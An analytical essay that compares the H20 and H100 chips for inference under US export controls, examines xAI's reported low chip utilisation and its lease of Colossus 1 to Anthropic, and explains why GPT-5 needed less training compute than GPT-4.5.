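| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
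| Link to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20, but the H20 has a fifth more memory and a fifth more memory bandwidth. The H20 also matches the H100's link speed, which BIS stopped restricting in 2023.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model runs in two stages. In the first, usually called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. All the tokens are available at the start, so the chip can load a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and one byte per weight, the chip performs about 2,000 operations for each byte it loads.

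In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the weights again for every new token. With a single user, the chip performs only two operations per byte it reads. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, gives a range of one to two.

Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform per byte read from memory to stay busy. With 8-bit numbers, this is about 590 for the H100 and 74 for the H20. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the figure at 214 with 16-bit numbers for the H100 NVL, a version with faster memory and slower arithmetic. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, but when a chip decodes for one user, its arithmetic units spend nearly all their time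 waiting for memory.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. The chip must read 70 GB for every token it writes:

H20: 70 GB / 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds, or 57 tokens per second

H100: 70 GB / 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 milliseconds, or 48 tokens per second

Each token requires about 140 billion operations. At peak speed, these take the H20 0.47 milliseconds and the H100 0.07, and either chip can do them while the next weights load. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it should run this task 19% faster.

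The H20's larger memory helps too. Besides the weights, the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far (the key-value cache) to avoid recalculating them. After loading 70 GB of weights, the H100 has 10 GB left and the H20 has 26 GB. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B stores about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so the H100 has room for about 30,000 tokens of conversation and the H20 for nearly 80,000. In practice both would have room for somewhat fewer, because the software also needs memory.

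### Where the H100 is faster

With a long prompt, the H100 can finish first. Reading 10,000 tokens with the same model takes 1.4 × 10^15 operations. At peak speed, that is 4.7 seconds on the H20 and 0.7 seconds on the H100. The H20 then makes up 3.4 milliseconds with each token it writes, so it catches up after about 1,200 tokens. For a single user, the H20 finishes first only if the answer is more than about an eighth as long as the prompt.

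Sharing a chip among many users has a similar effect. In a batch, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading time. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its reading at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 matches the H20's speed at about 44. With 250 requests, the H20 needs 118 milliseconds to give every user one more token, while the H100 still needs only 21.

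This calculation leaves out the key-value cache. Each conversation has its own, so batching doesn't reduce the time the chip spends reading each cache. When conversations are long, memory bandwidth still matters even with many users. A batch of 250 long conversations would not fit on one chip of either kind, so operators who want batches that large spread the model over several chips.

Training also favours the H100, because the chips process thousands of tokens together. At the same utilisation, Meta's 78-day run for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 17 months on the same number of H20s.

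### Checking the arithmetic

Real systems don't always reach the speed that their memory allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, serving one request at a time on four Nvidia chips. The L4 used 81% of its memory bandwidth, which is only 300 GB/s, while the H100 used 27% of its own. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall mainly to the host computer, which must launch the many small programs that make up each decoding step. The H100 finished each program so quickly that launching them took up most of the time.

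Such delays should matter less with a 70-billion-parameter model, because each small program has more data to read. But with a small model and the same software, the H20 and the H100 might generate text at about the same speed. The H20 would then lose its one-fifth advantage, and the H100's sevenfold lead in arithmetic would not make it faster.

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed but different memory, so comparing them shows how much memory matters under heavy load. Nvidia tested both chips running Llama 3.1 8B with prompts and answers of 128 tokens, sending requests as fast as the chips could handle them. The H100 produced 28,837 tokens per second and the H200 29,526. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth but was only 2% faster, as one would expect if memory no longer limited the chips' speed.

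Another set of measurements from Nvidia, for Llama 3.1 70B, shows why operators batch requests. Handling 25 requests at once instead of one raised total output from 75 to 1,565 tokens per second, while the gap between one user's tokens grew only from 13 to 15 milliseconds. At 250 requests, output reached 6,430 tokens per second, but the gap had grown to 35 milliseconds and the wait for the first token had risen from 0.03 to 0.7 seconds.

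*A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) reaches the same conclusion through simulations. Faster arithmetic greatly shortened prefill but barely affected decoding. Raising memory bandwidth from 2,000 to 3,200 GB/s improved prefill by just 3.5%, while decoding was much more sensitive to bandwidth. None of these studies tested an H20, so its lead in decoding is based on calculation. The tests suggest that the lead depends on good software and a lightly loaded chip.

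### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

By early 2025 the control list covered fast memory, but only as a separate product. It restricted memory chips that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre but exempted memory that the manufacturer had already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government restricted these two features, which TPP leaves out, through a notice to one company rather than by changing the published thresholds. It said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer, and the notice did not mention inference. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments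 in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s (Nvidia, 2025).

In July, during a trade truce with China, the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and a fifth more memory bandwidth.

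The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Both limits are about a third above the H200's figures, high enough to include AMD's rival MI325X. For each product, the exporter may send China at most half as much total TPP as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must not be a military user or give one remote access.

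A published rule about processors now includes a figure for memory bandwidth, but it affects only how officials review licence applications. The January rule left the control list unchanged, so whether a chip needs a licence still depends on TPP, density and whether the chip is meant for data centres. A new chip with a TPP of 1,500 and far faster memory than the H200 would not meet the listed thresholds, although BIS could restrict it with another individual notice.

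In November 2026 BIS went back to counting operations alone, in a rule on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s or H200s. The two chips have the same TPP, but 750 H200s have 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory than 750 H100s. A chip with the H20's TPP and a density below 3.2 isn't on the list of controlled chips, so it normally wouldn't count towards the total.

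The American limits are no longer the only obstacle to sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May 2026 that approved buyers had held off buying after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but in November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

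### Was TPP aimed at the right target?

In TPP's defense, BIS chose it to restrict training. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to catch chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". TPP is a good measure for that purpose. The H100's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, and a developer training a large model would find the H100 faster by roughly the same factor. Under the limit, developers could still buy seven times as many chips, but they had to pay for the extra chips, power and networking.

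The TPP limit also restrained large-scale use more than the single-user calculation suggests. A company with millions of customers batches their requests to keep costs down, and a busy H100 can then do several times the work of an H20.

The main objection is that training is no longer the only use of chips that matters. BIS had already named deployment as a concern in 2023, and models have since come to use far more computation after training, especially reasoning models, which produce long workings. Some systems also do better when they run for longer. The 70-billion-parameter model would take about 175 seconds on the H20 and 209 on the H100 to answer a 500-token question with 10,000 tokens. Demand for the H20 seems to have followed this shift. Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips, then ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models, according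 to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. The article also reports that buyers expected new restrictions, so some of those orders may have been stockpiling.

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, fit the objection less well, because they often read much more than they write. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens of code and writes a 500-token correction would need about 13.5 seconds on the H20 and 11 on the H100. If the operator keeps the key-value cache from earlier steps, the chip processes only the new text at each step, and the H20 may again be faster.

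Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference. In this kind of post-training, the model generates many attempts at each problem, and the developer adjusts the weights according to which succeed. Generating the attempts is decoding, so part of the training run also depends on memory bandwidth. Developers can generate thousands of attempts in large batches, which favours the H100, but long attempts fill the memory and limit the batch size. The H20's disadvantage in this part of training should therefore be smaller than its TPP suggests, by an amount that depends on the length of the attempts.

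## How much work xAI's half a million chips did

TPP rates a chip by its peak speed, which chips never reach in practice. In 2026 the shortfall was unusually large at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok language models. xAI had about half a million Nvidia chips, one of the largest known collections of any AI developer, but reportedly got about 11% of their peak speed.

### The memo

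SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, became xAI's president. In an April memo to staff about a reorganisation, he called the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low". A Business Insider reporter viewed the memo and quoted it in *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Nicolls planned to improve the performance significantly within two months.

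The 11% figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, not from that article. A person who had seen the data in an internal memo told the site that xAI's model FLOP utilisation (MFU) was around 11% "in recent weeks". Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives a slightly higher GPU count and adds a target of 50%, without a date. Nicolls's two months and the 50% target therefore come from different articles, and xAI may never have planned to reach 50% by June. No later MFU figure seems to have become public.

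A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get above 40%, and called 11% appallingly low. If 40% is the norm, xAI's chips did as much useful work as a well-run fleet of

500,000 × 0.11 / 0.40 = 137,500 chips

With 550,000 chips, the answer is about 151,000. At 11% utilization, Meta's 78-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 290 days on the same chips.

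These conversions assume the 11% applied to the whole fleet. Developers usually measure MFU on a particular training run, and The Information does not specify which chips the memo's figure covered. If it covered only the chips training models, the others may have been doing useful work running Grok for users.

### Low utilisation and idle chips

An MFU of 11% does not mean that 89% of xAI's chips were idle. Meta measured 38–43% MFU on Llama 3.1 while all the chips in the run were working on it. Wccftech's headline nonetheless suggests that xAI had switched on only one chip in nine, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* describes the other 89% of the computing power as going to waste.

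A chip can be fully occupied at a very low MFU. When the H100 in the earlier example generates an answer for one user with a 70-billion-parameter model, its memory delivers data as fast as it can, but the chip produces only 48 tokens per second. At 140 billion operations per token, that is 6.7 teraFLOP/s out of a possible 1,979, or 0.3%.

MFU also leaves out some of the arithmetic that chips do. During training, software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them for the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter and token, but MFU counts only the 6 that the model requires, which omits a quarter of the work.

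A chip can have no job at all, which is a separate problem from running a job inefficiently. IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025. That figure covers one site in an earlier year and probably measures how much of the equipment was in use, so it can't be combined with the 11%. The distinction affects the remedy. A fleet averages 11% if every chip trains at 11%, but also if half the chips train at 22% and the rest do nothing. The owner needs better software in the first case, while in the second it would also help to find more jobs for the idle chips or rent them out.

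Chips can also be busy without producing anything. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a brief personal summary of The Information's reporting, states that some teams at xAI reran finished tests to make their usage look better. This is thin evidence about xAI, but managers who judge teams by how busy their chips are give them an incentive to do this.

### Where a large cluster loses work

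In each training step, the developer divides a batch of text among many groups of chips. Each group calculates adjustments to the weights from its share of the text, and the groups then combine their adjustments. The next step can't begin until they finish. A large run has hundreds of thousands of steps or more, and each can lose time in several ways.

Some of the loss occurs inside the chip, where arithmetic units wait for data from memory. More occurs when chips exchange data. At two bytes each, the adjustments to Llama 3.1 405B's parameters come to 810 gigabytes. In the later part of its run, Meta processed about 16 million tokens per step, which took 16,384 chips roughly six seconds. If a developer split such a run between two buildings joined by a link carrying one terabit (125 gigabytes) per second, sending the adjustments would take 6.5 seconds, longer than the calculation itself.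 Software can hide part of the delay by sending early results while the chips work on later ones. But with 100,000 chips and the same number of tokens per step, the calculation would take only one second, while the transfer would still take 6.5.

Adding chips can lower utilisation even when nothing is broken. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) fell from 43% to 41% because the total batch stayed the same size, so each group of chips had less to do between exchanges of data.

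Since every group must finish before the next step, the slowest chip sets the pace. A chip may slow down because it is overheating, or because it received longer texts than the others. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in any given step. With 10,000 chips, the chance that at least one of them holds up the step is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

and with 100,000 chips a delay is almost certain.

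Failures stop the run. During 54 days of Llama 3.1's training, the Llama Team recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software bugs caused 54 interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 35. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, which agrees with the figure from Erben and colleagues.

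After a failure, engineers or their software replace the faulty machine and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training run's state, losing everything calculated since it was saved. If the developer saves every 20 minutes and a restart takes 10, each failure wastes about 20 minutes on average, 10 in lost work and 10 in waiting. That is about 11% of the time if a failure happens every three hours, and two thirds if one happens every half hour.

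The remedy is to save more often and restart faster. If the developer saved every two minutes and restarted in two, failures every half hour would waste only about 10% of the time, plus the time spent saving. Meta kept its run productive more than 90% of the time, and only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the Chinese company behind TikTok kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive 97% of the time.

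Chips may also sit idle if storage or the software that prepares the text cannot supply data fast enough. The Information also describes training as "bursty" because researchers run an experiment, then use the chips less while they study the results and decide what to try next.

Reinforcement learning also leaves chips waiting, because the model's attempts at a problem vary greatly in length. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds and one of 30,000 takes ten minutes. If the developer waits for the longest attempt before adjusting the weights, most of the chips are mostly idle for nine of those ten minutes. Developers can start on new problems in the meantime, but then some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Generating the attempts also has a low MFU, because memory limits its speed. A company that uses much of its compute for reinforcement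 learning will have a lower average MFU than one that mostly does pre-training, even if its engineers are equally good.

These losses multiply, so 11% doesn't require one spectacular fault. In an invented but plausible cluster, the chips reach 65% of peak when nothing holds them up, exchanges of data leave 80% of that, slow chips leave 90% of the remainder, and stoppages 90% again:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 42%

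If each of the four is considerably worse, the result is

0.50 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 11%

Nobody outside xAI knows its actual breakdown. Wccftech blames immature networking and software, with repeated bottlenecks in the supply of data.

### The lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of xAI's biggest rivals. On 6 May 2026, only weeks after Nicolls's memo, it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of xAI's Colossus 1, the older part of the Memphis complex. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, and on the same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits of its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying customers on most plans.

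Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to SpaceX's IPO prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. According to the prospectus, the payments cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the newer site where the company was training Grok 5, though *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) treats the full sum as rent for Colossus 1.

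In May, SpaceX leased 220,000 chips to Anthropic, which could then serve more customers. SpaceX gave up the use of those chips for the length of the lease, but the number of chips in its buildings stayed the same.

### Did mixed chips make Colossus 1 unsuitable for training?

Tom's Hardware offers a technical explanation for the lease, based on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. Colossus 1 contains about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, which belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. This mix slows training because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Inference doesn't have that problem, so a cluster that was inefficient for xAI's training could suit Anthropic's inference.

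One server, or a small group of identical ones, can answer a user's question without waiting for the other servers in the data center. An operator can therefore run one copy of the model on H100s and another on GB200s, each at its own speed.

As an explanation of the 11%, though, the mixture is much too weak. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, so only the GB200s would have to wait. Nvidia rates each of them at about 2,500 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, against 989 for the others. The total peak speed of Colossus 1 is therefore

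200,000 × 989 + 20,000 × 2,500 ≈ 248 million teraFLOP/s

If all 220,000 chips trained one model at the H100's pace, they would reach

220,000 × 989 ≈ 218 million teraFLOP/s

which is 88% of the total. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centres, counts about 30,000 GB200s, and with its figures the result is 83%. Either loss would bring a cluster from 40% MFU down to about 33–35%, a long way above 11%. xAI could also have avoided the loss by giving the GB200s a separate job. Nor can the 11% describe Colossus 1 alone if it applies to a fleet of about 500,000 chips, more than twice as many as the site holds.

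The headline claim that the site couldn't be used to train Grok is also too strong, since Tom's Hardware calls Colossus 1 Grok's original cluster. In a post that Willison reproduces, Musk wrote that he was willing to lease the site because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) advertises Colossus for training as well as inference, though the company is leasing out the site and so has a commercial interest in promoting it.

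Outsiders have given conflicting descriptions of the site. SemiAnalysis called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", excluding Google's. Lockwood, who keeps detailed public notes on supercomputers, mentions rumours that the first 100,000 H100s sat in four halls that were not designed to run as one system. Even if the rumours are right, a single hall held 25,000 chips, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

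The most specific account is *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on three sites at once but met delays connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, which were more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment made the delays worse, as did the mix of chips, since the other sites had been built mainly with Blackwell.

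This version fits the arithmetic better. If half the chips in a combined cluster were H100s and half were Blackwells, and all ran at the H100's speed, the cluster would lose about 43% of its peak speed instead of 12%. The distance alone would matter little, since light crosses ten miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but a link with too little capacity could hold up every step, as in the two-building example. Colossus 1 was apparently poorly suited to training jointly with the newer sites, but that doesn't mean it couldn't train a model by itself.

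SpaceX also had commercial reasons to lease the site. It was preparing to sell shares, it had capacity it was not fully using, and Anthropic was short of chips. SpaceX rented Anthropic part of Colossus 2 too, which contains only Blackwell chips according to Tom's Hardware, so mixed hardware cannot explain that lease. Anthropic has not published its utilisation at Colossus 1, so outsiders cannot tell how much more work the chips do for Anthropic than they did for xAI.

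### Idle data centres and difficult chips in China

In China, by contrast, computing capacity went unused in 2025 because many data centres lacked customers. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that local governments and investors had built hundreds of AI data centres after ChatGPT appeared, often with little experience of the business. She cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Many of the centres were in remote regions with cheap electricity, because their builders had expected customers to rent them for training. Demand then shifted towards inference, where being near users helps a data centre give them the quick answers they want.

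The 80% figure is a rough press estimate of how much equipment sat idle, so it is not comparable with xAI's MFU. Still, it means that the national total of installed chips was a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese developers could use. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus capacity. Such a network can find customers for idle chips, but it cannot move a remote centre closer to its users or turn scattered sites into one good training cluster.

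Chinese developers who had plenty of work for their chips met another obstacle. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. The sources blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

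Experts could nevertheless train large models on Ascend clusters. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at an MFU of 30%. Huawei had an incentive to present its chips well, and its engineers knew them better than its customers did. Together, the two reports suggest that utilisation on Ascend depended heavily on who was using it. This became more important in 2026, when Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200. As Chinese developers have to rely more on domestic chips, estimates of their computing power depend more on how well they can use those chips.

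### Can engineers fix it?

People who defend chip counts can reply that poor utilisation is temporary, because the chips are the scarce and expensive part and a company that owns them can hire engineers to improve the rest. *MegaScale* (2024) supports this, reporting that ByteDance reached an MFU of 55% on 12,288 chips, while a standard software package reached about 41% on the same task. Similarly, the owners of clusters in the 1990s came to accept the burden of operating them.

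Raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 11% to 40% would have multiplied xAI's useful work by 3.6 without new chips. A rival who dismissed the company because of its low MFU could therefore have been surprised within a few months. Over several years, a chip inventory is a reasonable guide to how much computation its owner could carry out, if the owner keeps the chips and the staff who understand them.

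The reply is less convincing in the shorter term. Hardware goes out of date while engineers are learning to use it, and each new generation of chips brings new software and new faults. The engineers are also scarce. Eight of Musk's co-founders at xAI left between January and April 2026, according to Business Insider, just as the company needed to repair its training systems. Meanwhile, its competitors were improving their models.

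SpaceX's next move shows that an owner may prefer to rent its chips to someone who can use them sooner. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from renting out computing power. IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, reports that in August Musk had renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". Nicolls told staff in November that they were falling behind Anthropic, by then one of SpaceX's largest compute customers.

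## GPT-5, a stronger model trained with less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 did better on most tests, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Until then, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT.

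### What outsiders know about the training runs

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure used in the comparison with DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the figure for GPT-4. Epoch inferred this from GPT-4.5's test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in other models. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because the method assumes that scores follow compute, its estimate cannot help test whether they do.

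The hardware suggests a much larger run. To estimate what the run cost, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low and high ends give

40,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (1.43 × 10^7) ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The true range is probably narrower, since the cluster size and the duration are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, but utilisation may have been below 40%. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a discussion excerpted by Lockwood that no single cluster was large enough, so the company had to train across several. He also said OpenAI was aiming for another tenfold jump. Ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which fits the hardware estimate.

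Epoch's list has no entry for GPT-5, and the separate article that judges its training run to be smaller than GPT-4.5's gives no compute figure. According to Epoch, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 was like them, it used at most about half the low hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 instead used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as the other estimate has it, we can't tell which run was larger. The hardware estimate deserves more trust because it doesn't depend on how well the model performed.

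The table lists these figures alongside scores on two tests. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The GPT-4 score comes from Epoch's test of the June 2023 version, and OpenAI reported the others when it released the models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% | – |
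| GPT-4.5 | roughly 1–6 × 10^26 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | no figure, very likely below GPT-4.5 | 86% | 75% |

GPT-5 had an advantage in these tests because it can reason at length before answering and GPT-4.5 cannot. With this reasoning switched off, GPT-5 scored 53% on SWE-bench Verified. The reasoning therefore accounts for 22 of the 37 points between the two models, but GPT-5 still led by 15 points without it.

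Wildeford's *GPT-5* reported a consensus that the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable progress in mathematical work, and Jesse Richardson, a leading election forecaster, thought it forecast elections poorly. They had been using the models OpenAI released just before GPT-5, which were already better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment to this quick succession of releases and calls GPT-5 a major leap over GPT-4.

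Both tests in the table also have answers that a computer can check, and OpenAI's newer training methods work best on such problems. Some people admired GPT-4.5 for qualities that are harder to score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there was "a magic to it". The evidence that GPT-5 is stronger is good for programming and science questions but weaker for conversation or literary style.

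### More ability from a small amount of training

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. Pre-training uses compute to learn from an enormous range of text, while reinforcement learning uses it on tasks the developer wants the model to do well.

OpenAI's earlier models give some idea of the size of the effect. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o, an ordinary language model from 2024, with o1-high, the reasoning model o1 set to think for longest. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a competition mathematics test. They thought o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. For o1 and related models, Epoch AI uses a wider range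 of 1 to 30% of the compute used to train their underlying models.

On Epoch's trend for GPQA Diamond, accuracy rises by around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An increase of 30% should then add

12 × log10(1.3) ≈ 1.4 points

and o1 gained 29. To gain 29 points along that trend, a developer would need about 260 times the compute.

Two things complicate this comparison. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, so some of the gain might come from a better starting model. o1-high also did far more computation for each answer. Part of the improvement therefore depends on computation that must be repeated for every question, which measures of training compute don't include. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from training and how much from running longer, especially since training taught the model to make good use of long reasoning.

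DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence on the first of these problems, because DeepSeek published the model it started from. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. (DeepSeek's paper gives the starting score as 15.6%.) The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer as it trained, so this case doesn't separate the effect of training from that of longer running time either.

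Reinforcement learning depends on what pre-training has already achieved, because a model that never solves a problem produces no successful attempts to learn from. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers scaled up earlier models because smaller ones "weren't smart enough" for an older form of reinforcement learning. The high returns to post-training in 2024 came from models that had already undergone very expensive pre-training.

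### Adding operations of unequal value

Before the reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. If P is pre-training compute and R is post-training compute, a simplified version of this rule is

ability ≈ a + b × log(P) + b × log(R)

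where a and b are constants. Ability here depends on the two amounts multiplied together, while a compute count adds them.

Epoch imagines a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, where tripling either one gives the same improvement. Tripling post-training costs another $4 million and tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, so a dollar of additional post-training buys a hundred times as much improvement. Total spending rises from $202 million to $206 million in the first case and to $602 million in the second, so an analyst who looks only at the total would expect the second model to be far better.

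The new methods also made the existing post-training budget more productive. Epoch estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match what used to take $202 million. Epoch warns that its estimate comes from limited data and that the saving varies between tests.

The formula also implies that post-training's advantage over pre-training is temporary. Once a developer spends equally on the two, an extra dollar brings the same gain in either. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. Growth would then have to slow, because each further increase would take a large part of the developer's budget. In September 2025, Epoch thought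 growth at this rate could not last much more than another year.

### Why OpenAI did not simply post-train GPT-4.5

If the two kinds of training multiply each other's value, OpenAI should have got the best model by applying its new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, and these take longer on a large model because it generates attempts more slowly. OpenAI also needed more problems with checkable answers, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI has not explained its decisions, so all of this is outsiders' reasoning.

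The compute needed to serve users was another reason to prefer a smaller model. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as pre-training it, so once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has taken about as much compute as pre-training did. A smaller model reduces both amounts, and its developer keeps saving compute for as long as people use it.

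OpenAI's prices show how large the difference was for customers. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 when it came out. Suppose a customer sends 2,000 tokens and wants an answer of 1,000:

GPT-4.5: $0.15 + $0.15 = $0.30

GPT-5: $0.0025 + $0.01 = $0.0125

OpenAI charges for a model's reasoning as output. If GPT-5 writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the request costs $0.0625, still about a fifth of the $0.30 it would cost with GPT-4.5. Prices also reflect OpenAI's profit or loss, so they are only a rough guide to the computation used.

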